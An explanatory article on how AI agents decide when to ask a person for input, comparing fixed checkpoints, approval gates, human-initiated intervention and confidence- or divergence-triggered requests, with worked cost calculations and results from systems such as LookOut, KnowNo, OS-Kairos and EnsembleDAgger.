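# When AI agents should ask for human feedback: confidence thresholds, divergence triggers and fixed schedules

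## What does it mean for an agent to ask on demand?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as reading files, running code, filling in web forms and placing orders. People rarely tell the agent everything it will need to know, and a person may later have to supply a missing fact, correct a mistake or approve a step. The system's designer must decide what triggers that involvement. An agent asks on demand when it makes the request itself, because something it computed during the task indicates that it needs input. The usual alternative is a schedule, under which a person checks the work at points the designer fixed before the task began.

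In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) gave agents quotes from four suppliers and told them to pick the cheapest one that could deliver in time, but didn't tell them the delivery deadline. Without the deadline, an agent can still separate current quotes from superseded ones and work out what each supplier's goods would cost on arrival, but it should not choose a supplier. Suppose the cheapest supplier needs ten weeks, the next cheapest needs three, and the manager who delegated the purchase must have the goods within four. An agent that goes by price alone will order from the ten-week supplier, and nothing in its log will look like an error.

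### Four ways to bring in a person

Under *schedule-driven intervention*, the agent stops at set points, called checkpoints, so the manager can inspect its work. These might come after every step, every tenth step or each phase. If the purchase has a checkpoint after each phase, the manager first sees four correctly copied quotes, then four correct cost calculations, then the choice of the ten-week supplier. The manager can still correct that choice at the last checkpoint, provided the delivery time is on the screen and the manager thinks to look at it.

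An *action gate* requires approval for certain kinds of action, such as payments or deletions, however sure the agent is. Here the order cannot go out until the manager clicks a button. The gate comes after the agent has done all the work, and the manager may see only a name and a price. According to *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), coding agents typically set their gates by category of tool, so a harmless command and a destructive one can produce the same approval prompt.

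With *human-initiated intervention*, the manager decides when to step in. The manager follows the agent's progress, notices a ten-week quote at the top of the list and intervenes. The agent doesn't need to be clever, but somebody has to watch every purchase, even when nothing goes wrong.

An agent makes a *demand-driven request* when, for example, it is about to rank the suppliers, finds no delivery limit in its instructions and asks the manager. Systems use different signals to decide when to ask. Many use confidence, the agent's estimate of the probability that its next action, or its whole task, will turn out right. *VeriOS* (2025) describes two agents for operating phones and computers. OS-Kairos scores its confidence in each action and asks when the score falls below a threshold, while GEM asks when a situation looks unlike its known data. The agent in *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026)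 instead counts failures, meaning sub-tasks that run past a step limit, and calls for a human after more than three in a row. Its count would stay at zero throughout the purchase, because nothing visibly fails.

Real systems mix these arrangements. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype that operates a web browser, uses all four. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee who books a shuttle to work. The employee must accept the agent's plan before the agent carries it out, which is a fixed checkpoint. During the booking, the employee can take over the browser to choose another seat, and must approve the final booking. The agent can also stop to ask for help, though it is instructed to do so only after other attempts have failed.

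Sometimes a single rule combines demand-driven requests with action gates. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the agent calls a person if its probability of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. Only the confidence test is demand-driven; the other two conditions are action gates. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) add a coordinating program that filters the agents' questions and can itself call for a review when costs build up or behaviour looks odd. This review is also demand-driven because the signal arises while the task runs.

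In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the mixture shifts with the user's experience and the complexity of the task. By default the user approves each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 13% of its stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, like the one with the missing delivery date. When several arrangements run at once like this, it is hard to tell which of them produced a good result.

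### Mixed initiative

The idea that a machine should sometimes act, sometimes ask and sometimes keep quiet is older than language models, and researchers in human-computer interaction call it mixed-initiative interaction. Marti Hearst, introducing the essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (1999), described it as a flexible strategy in which the human and the computer each contribute what they do best at the most appropriate time. The definition in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) adds that control shifts with context and ability and isn't assigned in advance.

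The same year, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* turned the idea into a calculation. His test system, LookOut, was an add-on to Microsoft's email program. Whenever the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text the probability *p* that the user wanted to schedule something, using a classifier that Horvitz's team had initially trained on about 1,000 messages. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or draft an appointment. If LookOut wrongly did nothing, the user could start it by clicking an icon, and if it asked a question and got no answer, the question disappeared after a while.

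LookOut chose the option with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of an option over the possible situations, weighted by their probabilities. For acting, this is

EU(act) = *p* × u(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, not wanted),

where each u is a value between 0 and 1 for one outcome. Asking and doing nothing have formulas of the same form.

Suppose acting is worth 1 if the user wants an appointment and 0 if not, doing nothing is worth the reverse, and asking is worth 0.8 either way, since a question takes a little attention. The expected utilities of acting, doing nothing and asking are then *p*, 1 − *p* and 0.8. Doing nothing is best when *p* is below 0.2, acting is best when it is above 0.8, and in between LookOut should ask. If the user is deep in other work and a question is worth only 0.6, the range for asking shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.6. If the value of a question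 drops below 0.5, asking is never best. So when there is a 30% chance that the user wants help, LookOut should ask an idle user but leave a busy one alone. Horvitz's list of twelve principles includes a warning about "bothering a user needlessly".

LookOut also let users set the two thresholds by hand. Horvitz pointed out that anyone who does this is assuming some set of utilities, even if they haven't written them down. An agent's confidence threshold likewise reflects a judgment about how much harm errors do and how much questions burden the user.

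The purchasing agent can place the order, ask for the date or hold off. Unlike LookOut, it can also search old orders for the date, or ask and continue the cost calculations while it waits. Wang and colleagues built a model that includes all these options and assigns separate penalties to delay, searching, notifying the manager and the time the manager spends answering. For some values of these penalties, an agent with calculations still to do should ask at once, because the answer can arrive while it works, whereas an otherwise identical agent with nothing left to do should search first.

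Horvitz's scheme values each possible interruption as if the others did not exist, which becomes a problem when there are many. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) reports that a decision rule of this kind let through so many suggestions that they had to be capped at one per minute. Blackwell (2021) raises a different problem in *Mixed Initiative Interaction*, a set of Cambridge lecture slides. The system acts when *the agent believes* that acting is better, so if the agent's probabilities are wrong, the calculation based on them is wrong too.

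### Burden, quality and two kinds of error

Comparing these arrangements requires two measures. *Human burden* is the effort that requests and checks demand of people, including how many there are, how long they take to answer, the interruptions and the time spent monitoring the agent. *Decision quality* is how good the outcomes are once human input is included. Researchers measure it by success rate, the harm caused by errors or a quality rating.

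Systems with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other needed 29.6%.

Counting questions alone is also misleading. In one calculation by Wang and colleagues, an agent asks sooner if it can withdraw a question after finding the answer itself. This raises the probability that the manager has to answer from 0.50 to 0.75, but the total cost, including the manager's time, falls from 3.60 to 3.55 because the task finishes earlier. They also tested a rule that agents always ask and never search. Over 864 simulated sets of tasks, its total cost was on average 30.9% higher than that of the best possible policy. The excess was 6.3% when the human was always available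 and 60.1% when the human was available only a quarter of the time.

An agent can fail to ask when it should have (a *miss*) or ask when the answer changes nothing that matters (a *needless request*). *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) describes the same tension in planning, where too many questions burden the user, but an agent that commits too early may misread what the user wanted. The table uses invented counts for 100 purchases, in 20 of which the agent lacks something it needs.

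| Agent | Asks, and should | Needless requests | Misses | Rightly carries on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks selectively | 15 | 10 | 5 | 70 |
| Always asks | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Never asks | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 |

An agent can avoid all misses by always asking, or all needless requests by never asking, so either error rate means little without the other. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) gives an example in which alarms call back an AI model instead of a person. Programs written by Mistral-Medium-3.5 missed 51% of their own failures, compared with 94% and 86% for programs by two other models. That lower miss rate is less impressive because half of the Mistral programs raised an alarm every day.

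Filling in such a table requires knowing which cases called for a question. Wang and colleagues knew because they had left the date out themselves, but this is much harder to know outside experiments. Mozannar and colleagues had no record of the right moments to interrupt, so they worked out Magentic-UI's instructions by trying the system. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments and ask unnecessary questions.

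The quality of an agent's signal limits how low it can keep both errors. An agent has good *calibration* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the purchases it rates at 80% confidence should turn out right. If only 60% do, the agent is overconfident, and a rule to ask below 75% confidence will let all of those purchases through.

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead measures ranking, as the probability that the signal ranks a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three purchases went right, with confidence of 95%, 90% and 70%, and two went wrong, with confidence of 80% and 60%. The failure has the lower confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a failure and a success, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

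A confidence signal can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. An agent that gives every purchase 80% confidence and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help decide which purchases to ask about. Another agent might give 99% to every purchase that goes right and 97% to every one that goes wrong. Its confidence in the failures is far too high, but its AUROC is 1, and a designer can catch every failure by having the agent ask whenever its confidence is below 98%.

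### The case against schedules

The case for asking on demand usually starts with where errors occur in a long task. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen. Many steps were routine, and errors clustered at a few risky moments, when the agent either got stuck repeating a useless action or drifted from the user's goal while each action still looked plausible. If every step is checked, most of the checks are therefore unnecessary, while a check at the end often comes too late to correct the drift. Wei and colleagues report that checks triggered by events worked better than checks at fixed intervals and cost less. However, their checks call a stronger model rather than a person, so the study provides evidence about where errors occur but doesn't measure the burden on humans.

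Others make the argument about people directly. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, want intervention to be "event-driven rather than continuous", because continuous involvement would cancel the efficiency gained from automation. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, argue that human expertise is most valuable at a few decision points, and built a pause that depends on uncertainty as an alternative to fixed checkpoints. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that stepwise oversight can turn automation into a stream of approval prompts, and Luo and Leon-Garcia add that reviewers do worse work when the prompts come too often. Anthropic advises against requiring humans to approve every action, because it expects this to create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

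If a manager inspects every phase of the purchase, two of the three checks cover copying and arithmetic that are already correct. If the manager instead checks every tenth step and the order goes out at step seven, the manager learns of the ten-week delivery only after the money has gone.

Most of this is a case against schedules that check too often or at the wrong times. One fixed check just before the order, showing the delivery times, would catch the mistake with very little effort. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) points out that engineers have long set inspection intervals for railway tracks and factories by weighing the labour of inspection against losses from breakdowns. Designers of agents need not pick intervals blindly either. A scheduled check also happens whether or not the agent suspects a problem. An agent that assumes only price matters will be highly confident in the ten-week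 supplier and won't ask.

An agent that asks on demand interrupts people at irregular intervals, and there is also some evidence that people like to know when an interruption is coming. Blackwell describes experiments by Christine Yu Guo in which participants made labelling decisions with a computer's help. They reported the most stress when the computer took the initiative at irregular intervals, less when it kept a steady rhythm, and the least when they set the pace themselves.

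## How does an agent turn its confidence into a decision to ask?

An agent that has estimated its chance of being right still needs a rule for deciding whether to ask. The usual rule comes from pattern recognition, the study of programs that sort inputs, such as scanned letters, into classes. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the rule to C. K. Chow's 1957 work. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow described the best rule for declining to classify uncertain cases and derived the relation between a program's error rate and the share of cases it declines. A declined case can go to a person, so an agent can use the same rule to decide when to ask.

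### Weighing an error against a request

Suppose a wrong action costs *E*, a request costs *R*, and the person who answers is always right. If the agent's confidence in its best action is *p*, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *E*. Asking costs *R* whatever happens. The agent should therefore ask when *R* < (1 − *p*) × *E*, which rearranges to

*p* < 1 − *R*/*E*.

With *E* = 100 and *R* = 5, the threshold is 0.95. An agent that is 90% sure should ask, because acting has an expected loss of 10, more than the 5 for asking. If *E* is only 20, the threshold drops to 0.75, and the same agent should carry on because its expected loss is only 2. Once *R* equals *E*, the threshold is zero and the agent should never ask. An agent exactly at the threshold can do either, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) notes. Horvitz's LookOut example fits the same rule, with *E*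 = 1 and *R* = 0.2 giving its upper threshold of 0.8.

The costs can vary from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost that depends on the input, so *R* can rise when the manager is in a meeting or several agents are waiting for the same person. The agent also doesn't need to know *p* exactly. With a threshold of 0.95, confidences of 0.5 and 0.6 lead to the same decision. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) therefore replaces the estimate of *p* with a set of yes-or-no classifiers, each trained only to determine which side of the threshold a case falls on.

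People make mistakes too. If the person gives a wrong answer with probability *e*, and the agent follows it, asking costs *R* + *e* × *E*. The agent should then ask when

*p* < 1 − *e* − *R*/*E*.

If the person is wrong 10% of the time, the two thresholds fall from 0.95 to 0.85 and from 0.75 to 0.65. Asking is worthwhile only when the agent's confidence is at least *R*/*E* below the person's accuracy, 1 − *e*.

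All this assumes that *p* is correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which did better in tests on remote-sensing images. An agent could likewise have one threshold for placing orders and another for cancelling them, if it tends to be overconfident about only one.

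### When an answer would change nothing

Low confidence doesn't by itself justify a request. An answer helps only if it could lead the agent to do something different. The value of information measures how much it helps, as the lowest expected cost the agent can reach by acting now, minus the expected cost if it could hear the answer first. If P(*s*) is the probability of situation *s*, and c(*a*, *s*) is the cost of action *a* in that situation, then

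value of information = min<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*s*</sub> P(*s*) c(*a*, *s*) − Σ<sub>*s*</sub> P(*s*) min<sub>*a*</sub> c(*a*, *s*).

The agent should ask when this value is greater than *R*.

The purchasing agent in the earlier example doesn't know the deadline. The cheapest supplier delivers in ten weeks and the next cheapest in three. The agent gives a 70% chance that ten weeks is soon enough and a 30% chance that only the three-week supplier will do. A late delivery costs 100 and a question costs 5. Ordering from the ten-week supplier has an expected cost of 0.3 × 100 = 30. Ordering from the three-week supplier costs the difference in price, whatever the deadline. If the agent knew the deadline, it would pay the difference only 30% of the time.

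| Extra price of the three-week supplier | Best order without asking | Expected cost without asking | Expected cost with the answer | Value of information | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Three-week | 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | No |
| 8 | Three-week | 8 | 2.4 | 5.6 | Yes |
| 40 | Ten-week | 30 | 12 | 18 | Yes |

The agent is equally uncertain about the deadline in every row, but it should ask in only two of them. If the cheapest supplier were also the fastest, the agent would choose it whatever the deadline, so the value of information would be zero.

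In the top row, the agent orders from the three-week supplier although it is only 30% sure that this is the right choice. The worst it can do is overpay by 2, and with *E* = 2 and *R* = 5 the threshold is below zero, so it doesn't ask. A threshold of 0.95, set with late deliveries in mind, would make it ask even though this order doesn't risk a late delivery. Chow's rule and the value of information agree as long as *E* is the cost of the mistake the agent would actually make if it didn't ask. That cost depends on the action, so a single threshold for all of an agent's actions can't account for it.

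*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes confidence thresholds as brittle because designers have to retune them for each task. Its agents instead weigh the expected gain from a question against the effort it requires from the user. In 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this approach matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 points of utility when each question carried a high penalty. The method has no threshold to tune, but someone still has to decide how bad a wrong diagnosis is compared with asking another question.

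The calculation also assumes that the agent can use the answer. *VeriOS* reports a test in which researchers added correct question-and-answer records to the prompts of agents that operate phones and computers. On ordinary screens, the share of steps that a 7-billion-parameter model completed successfully fell from 37.8% to 30.5%. For a model ten times larger, it fell by about one percentage point.

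### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get *p* is to have the model state its confidence. *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ARIA, which checks customers of the payment service TikTok Pay against watchlists. After making a preliminary decision, ARIA answers a fixed set of questions about its own reasoning, such as what it has assumed and whether it knows the relevant rules. It then rates its confidence as high, moderate or low. If the rating is moderate or low and it has questions left in its budget, it asks a compliance expert.

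A word like "moderate" is hard to compare with 1 − *R*/*E*, since it could mean 0.6 or 0.9. Even a number can mislead when one outcome is rare. Only 156 of the 11,846 cases in He and colleagues' test were real matches, so an agent that always answered "no match" would have been right 98.7% of the time. An agent that is 98% sure of "no match" is therefore less sure than if it knew nothing about the customer. If missing a match is more than fifty times as bad as asking a question, the agent should ask.

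Designers can also estimate confidence from the model's token probabilities. A language model writes in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence, but the product shrinks as the sentence gets longer, so a wordy plan looks less certain than a short one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by presenting the possible plans as a multiple-choice question. The model answers with a single letter, and the probability of that letter serves as its confidence in the plan. This method requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

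Another approach is to run the model several times and count how often the answers agree. Answers that mean the same thing have to count as agreeing, because "open the drawer and put the sponge in" and "put the sponge in the drawer after opening it" are the same plan. Ren and colleagues tried a version with 20 differently worded prompts. It often worked well, but took 20 times as much computing. In some scenarios none of the 20 runs produced the right option, so that option got a probability of zero.

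Finally, a designer can train a separate predictor on past successes and failures. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, did this for a small model that writes programs. The predictor uses three running averages, which reflect how uncertain the model has been about its tokens so far, to estimate the probability that the finished program will pass its tests. Unlike a stated confidence, this probability is based on past results, but someone has to collect those results for each model and type of task.

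A confidence score from any of these sources may measure the wrong thing. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates doubt about an output from doubt about whether the agent has the information it needs. In the paper's example, an employee asks whether the travel policy allows a laptop purchase for a contractor. The system finds passages about employees' spending limits but almost nothing about contractors. A model could summarise those passages perfectly, and be justifiably confident in its summary, without having the answer. Similarly, the purchasing agent can be confident in its arithmetic even when it lacks the deadline.

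*Classification with Reject Option* distinguishes ambiguous cases, in which the data fit several answers, from novel ones, in which there was little or no similar data to learn from. A question can often settle an ambiguous case. In a novel case, *p* is based on almost no relevant data, so a high value is no reason to skip the question. How well confidence values like this predict mistakes in practice has to be measured separately for each agent.

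### KnowNo and conformal prediction

If a model's confidence is unreliable, a designer can't simply put it into Chow's formula. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, avoids this problem by checking the model's confidence scores against past cases. Ren and colleagues used it in KnowNo, a system for robots that follow spoken-style instructions. KnowNo is an influential early example of a language model that asks for help on a statistical basis. With KnowNo, the designer chooses an acceptable failure rate instead of estimating *E* and *R*.

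Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a confidence to each option. KnowNo uses the following steps to decide whether the robot should ask, shown here for a target success rate of 85%.

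1. Before the robot is put to work, people collect 400 scenarios of the same kind and mark the right option in each.
2. For each scenario, the system records 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option. A high score means that the model gave the right option little credit.
3. The system sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (400 + 1) × 0.85, rounded up, which is the 341st. If that score is 0.88, the cut-off for confidence is 1 − 0.88 = 0.12. In at least 341 of the 400 scenarios, the right option had a confidence of 0.12 or more.
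4. In a new scenario, the system keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.12.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

With invented confidences for two versions of the instruction, this works out as follows.

| Option | "Put the bowl in the microwave" | "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.52 | 0.86 |
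| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Put the plastic bowl in the sink | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Put the metal bowl in the sink | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| An option not listed here | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| **Options that remain** | Plastic bowl, metal bowl | Plastic bowl |
| **Robot's decision** | Ask which bowl | Act |

Here the decision depends on the robot's confidence in its second option as well as its top one. If the top option has a confidence of 0.80, the robot asks when the second has 0.13 but acts when the other four have 0.05 each. A threshold on the top confidence alone would treat both cases the same.

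The guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 99% over the draw of the 400 calibration scenarios, the robot succeeds in at least 85% of new scenarios from the same distribution. To reach the 99%, Ren and colleagues make the cut-off slightly more cautious than in step 3, in case the 400 scenarios happen to be easy. The guarantee holds even if the model's confidences are inaccurate, but then more options pass the cut-off and the robot asks more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain letters, the planning success rate stayed at 87% but the share of scenarios in which the robot asked for help rose from 67% to 86%.

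The 85% is an average over scenarios, so a robot can reach it by always succeeding with clear instructions, which make up three quarters of its work, and succeeding with only 40% of the vague ones. The guarantee also doesn't limit the number of requests. If the confidences are true probabilities, the method minimizes the average number of options, which isn't quite the same as minimizing how often it interrupts people.

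The calculation for a single decision doesn't carry over directly to a long task, because each step changes what the robot faces next. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) stresses that calibrating each step separately doesn't ensure calibration over the whole run. Ren and colleagues instead calibrate on entire tasks. They score each past task by the lowest confidence the model gave to a right action at any step, and set the cut-off from those scores. If that lowest confidence passes the cut-off, the right action passes at every other step too, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

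In one test, a robot arm using KnowNo sorted three toy food items according to a simulated person's tastes, only some of which it knew. It succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, close to the 75% target, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials, so a person could rarely have left it to work alone. A simpler rule, which kept adding options until their confidences summed to a set level, had about the same success but needed help at 72% of steps and in every trial.

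Several things can break the guarantee:

- The new scenarios may differ from the calibration set. An agent calibrated on orders for office supplies has no guarantee when it starts buying machine parts.
- The person may answer wrongly, since the proof assumes accurate help.
- The description the model receives may leave out an object in the room.
- The robot may choose the right action and then fail to carry it out. In a test in an office kitchen, the plan was right in 87% of trials, above the 85% target, but the robot completed the task in only 76%.

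Later work loosens some of these requirements. KnowNo needs a short list of options, whereas *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a model's freely sampled answers. It uses one calibration to decide whether to answer and another to choose which sampled answers to show the user. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) updates the cut-off during training instead of fixing it from a single set of past cases. It then reaches the intended coverage only in the long run, and only if the agent's policy stabilizes, so coverage isn't guaranteed on early tasks.

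*From Debate to Decision* (2026) takes its confidence scores from a group of language models that debate a multiple-choice question. If one answer passes the cut-off, the system acts on it, and if several do, it calls a human. If none does, it flags the case as an anomaly, which KnowNo doesn't treat separately. The guarantee again holds on average across cases. If the models confidently agree on a wrong answer, only that answer passes the cut-off, and the system acts on it without calling a human.

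### A score for every action: OS-Kairos

KnowNo leaves the language model unchanged and calibrates its output. *OS-Kairos* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a phone agent to produce a confidence score with every tap, swipe and typed text. The researchers gave an existing agent about 1,000 instructions for ordinary apps, many of them vague or likely to run into pop-ups. At each step GPT-4o, a stronger model, proposed its own action and rated the agent's from 1 to 5. The researchers checked these records and trained the agent on them, so it learned to predict the rating GPT-4o would give. The trained agent asks for help when its score is below 4.

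On test instructions from the same collection, OS-Kairos completed 88.2% of tasks, compared with 14.3% for the original agent and 55.9% for a version trained on the same actions without the scores. We can learn little from these figures about the value of asking a real person, because whenever OS-Kairos asked for help, the evaluation filled in the correct action from the answer key. The helper was never wrong, and requests carried no penalty. Under those conditions more requests can only raise the success rate, and it did rise as Cheng and colleagues raised the threshold. This test can't show whether 4 is the right threshold, because it has no *R*.

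Cheng and colleagues also ran 50 instructions on real phones, where the helper had to work out the answer:

| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Original agent, no help | 26% |
| GPT-4o alone | 36% |
| OS-Kairos, helped by GPT-4o | 32% |
| OS-Kairos, helped by a person | 70% |

With only 50 instructions, the first three rows differ by only a few tasks, but the jump to 70% is large. This result fits the formula that includes *e*. GPT-4o failed at most of these tasks on its own, so handing it the hard steps barely helped, while a person could usually get past them.

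A confidence threshold for single steps can also look stricter than it is. If each step independently has a 0.95 probability of being right, a ten-step task succeeds with probability 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.60. On AITZ, an established collection of phone tasks, OS-Kairos got 87.5% of steps right with help from the answer key but completed only 24.5% of tasks. When one wrong step can ruin a task, *E* has to include the loss of the whole task, which raises the threshold for each step.

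OS-Kairos asked for help at more than 70% of the steps where GPT-4o's ratings indicated that it needed help, and in its own test set it did not ask at 96.4% of the other steps. Its judgement depended heavily on which model supplied the ratings. When Cheng and colleagues used Qwen-VL-Max instead of GPT-4o, the agent's decisions about whether to ask were right 57.6% of the time, down from 86.9%, and it asked more often.

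A low score also doesn't explain what is wrong. The user gets the phone mid-task and has to work out why the agent stopped. *VeriOS*, whose team overlaps with that of OS-Kairos, criticises this and trains an agent to ask a specific question that the user can answer without touching the phone. The agent first has to identify the kind of problem, such as missing information, a sensitive action or a choice between several plausible options. Existing agents identified it correctly on 47% to 61% of screens, and the trained agent did so on 80%.

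### Waiting before asking

Chow's rule compares asking now with acting now, but an agent in the middle of a task can also continue and decide later, once it has seen more. Shaikh calculated how much difference the option to wait makes for *self-escalation*, in which a small model hands a task to a larger one partway through its answer. The helper is a model rather than a person, but the decision has the same form.

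The small model estimates the probability that its finished answer will be correct, and updates the estimate after each token by Bayes' rule. If the estimate starts at 0.6, the odds are 3 to 2. A signal twice as common in correct answers as in wrong ones doubles the odds to 3 to 1, raising the estimate to 0.75, while one twice as common in wrong answers halves the odds to 3 to 4, lowering it to about 0.43.

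At the last step, when no more evidence can arrive, the best threshold is 1 − *e* − *R*/*E*, where *e* is now the larger model's error rate. In Shaikh's simulation, *E* = 1, *R* = 0.15 and *e* = 0.1, so this threshold is 0.75. A one-step rule compares handing over now with finishing the answer alone, and also counts the cost of the remaining tokens. With 39 tokens left at 0.002 each, its threshold is 0.75 + 0.078 = 0.828.

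A model with an estimate of 0.6 would therefore hand over at once. But suppose one more token would reveal for certain whether the answer will be right, and that the small loss from later tokens can be ignored. Handing over now incurs a loss of 0.15, plus a 10% chance of an error with a loss of 1, for an expected loss of 0.25. If the model waits, it incurs a loss of 0.002 for the token and then needs to hand over only 40% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.002 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.102. Waiting has less than half the expected loss, even though the model's estimate is well below the threshold.

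Real tokens reveal much less than that, so Shaikh worked backwards from the last step to find the best threshold at each point. The threshold rose only from 0.02 to 0.08 over most of the answer, then jumped to 0.75 at the end. So the model should hand over early only if it is almost certain to fail.

| Rule in the simulation | Tasks handed over | Correct answers | Computing and handover cost per task |
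|---|---|---|---|
| One-step rule | 68% | 93.4% | 0.129 |
| Best threshold at each step | 40% | 96.0% | 0.111 |

Waiting can be worse when tokens cost more. When Shaikh raised the cost per token tenfold, the best threshold was close to 1 for the first 20 of the 40 tokens, so the small model should hand over almost immediately. At that rate, finishing the answer would cost about 0.8 in tokens alone, compared with 0.25 for a handover.

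No choice of threshold helps when the model is confidently wrong. Shaikh made some of the failing answers in the simulation look exactly like successful ones. As their share of the failures rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of tasks handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, even though the model needed more help. Shaikh concludes that designers gain more from improving the confidence estimate than from refining the rule that uses it.

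Shaikh then tried self-escalation on 257 programming tasks, with two real models that solved 62.3% and 80.9% of the tasks on their own. The small model handed the task to the large one whenever its estimate fell below 0.5, which happened in 37% of tasks and, on average, 29% of the way through the answer. Together the models solved 74.7% of the tasks with about as many tokens as the small model used alone, because the small model abandoned many answers early. Waiting for the complete answer before handing over took 41% more tokens than the small model used alone to reach 75%. This comparison counts tokens from both models equally, although the large model's tokens cost more to produce. The experiment also used one fixed threshold, so only the simulation supports the advantage of a changing threshold.

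The small model failed 97 of the tasks, and the large model could solve only 54 of those. Even a perfect warning of failure would not have helped with the other 43, because the large model couldn't solve them either.

An agent with a human helper has less reason to wait before asking in two situations. The first is when the person may take a long time to reply and the agent has other work to do. In Wang and colleagues' model, such an agent can gain by asking early and working in the meantime. The second is when the agent can do harm partway through a task, for example by sending an email or placing an order. Shaikh's model assumes that only a wrong final answer causes harm, but once an order has gone out, further evidence comes too late. Just before such a step, the agent should use the threshold for the last step, even if many steps remain.

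## How does an agent detect that its predictions diverge?

A divergence trigger makes an agent ask for help when two predictions, or a prediction and the actual outcome, differ by more than a set amount, whereas a confidence threshold compares a single number with a cut-off. For example, the purchasing agent can work out which supplier it would choose if the deadline were four weeks away, and which if it were twelve. If the choices differ, it may have a reason to ask which deadline applies.

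Much of the research is on robots that learn tasks by imitating an expert. A driving program that has seen only an expert's laps has no examples of getting back onto the road, because the expert never left it. An algorithm called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) therefore lets the learner drive while the expert supplies the right action for every situation it gets into. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, pointed out that this constant work soon exhausts a human driver. They and others looked for rules to pick out the few situations worth asking about. In most of these systems, the expert takes over the controls for a while, which rescues the current attempt and gives the learner new examples.

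### Several models disagree about the same case

One approach, called query by committee, is to train several models for the same task and ask for human feedback where their answers differ. Unlike repeated runs of one model, the models start from different random settings or learn from different samples of the data. Training leads them to similar answers where examples are plentiful, but they extrapolate in different ways where examples are scarce, so disagreement is a sign of an unfamiliar case.

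Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, used this to decide when a learner should hand control to an expert. If *K* networks propose the actions *a*<sub>1</sub>, ..., *a*<sub>*K*</sub>, and their mean is *ā*, the disagreement is

variance = (1/*K*) Σ<sub>*k*</sub> (*a*<sub>*k*</sub> − *ā*)².

Here is an invented example in which four networks propose steering angles in degrees and the threshold is 10.

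| Situation | Proposed angles | Mean | Variance | Who steers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar road | 4, 5, 5, 6 | 5 | 0.5 | Learner |
| Unfamiliar junction | −10, 0, 10, 20 | 5 | 125 | Expert |

The mean is 5 degrees in both situations, so only the variance tells them apart.

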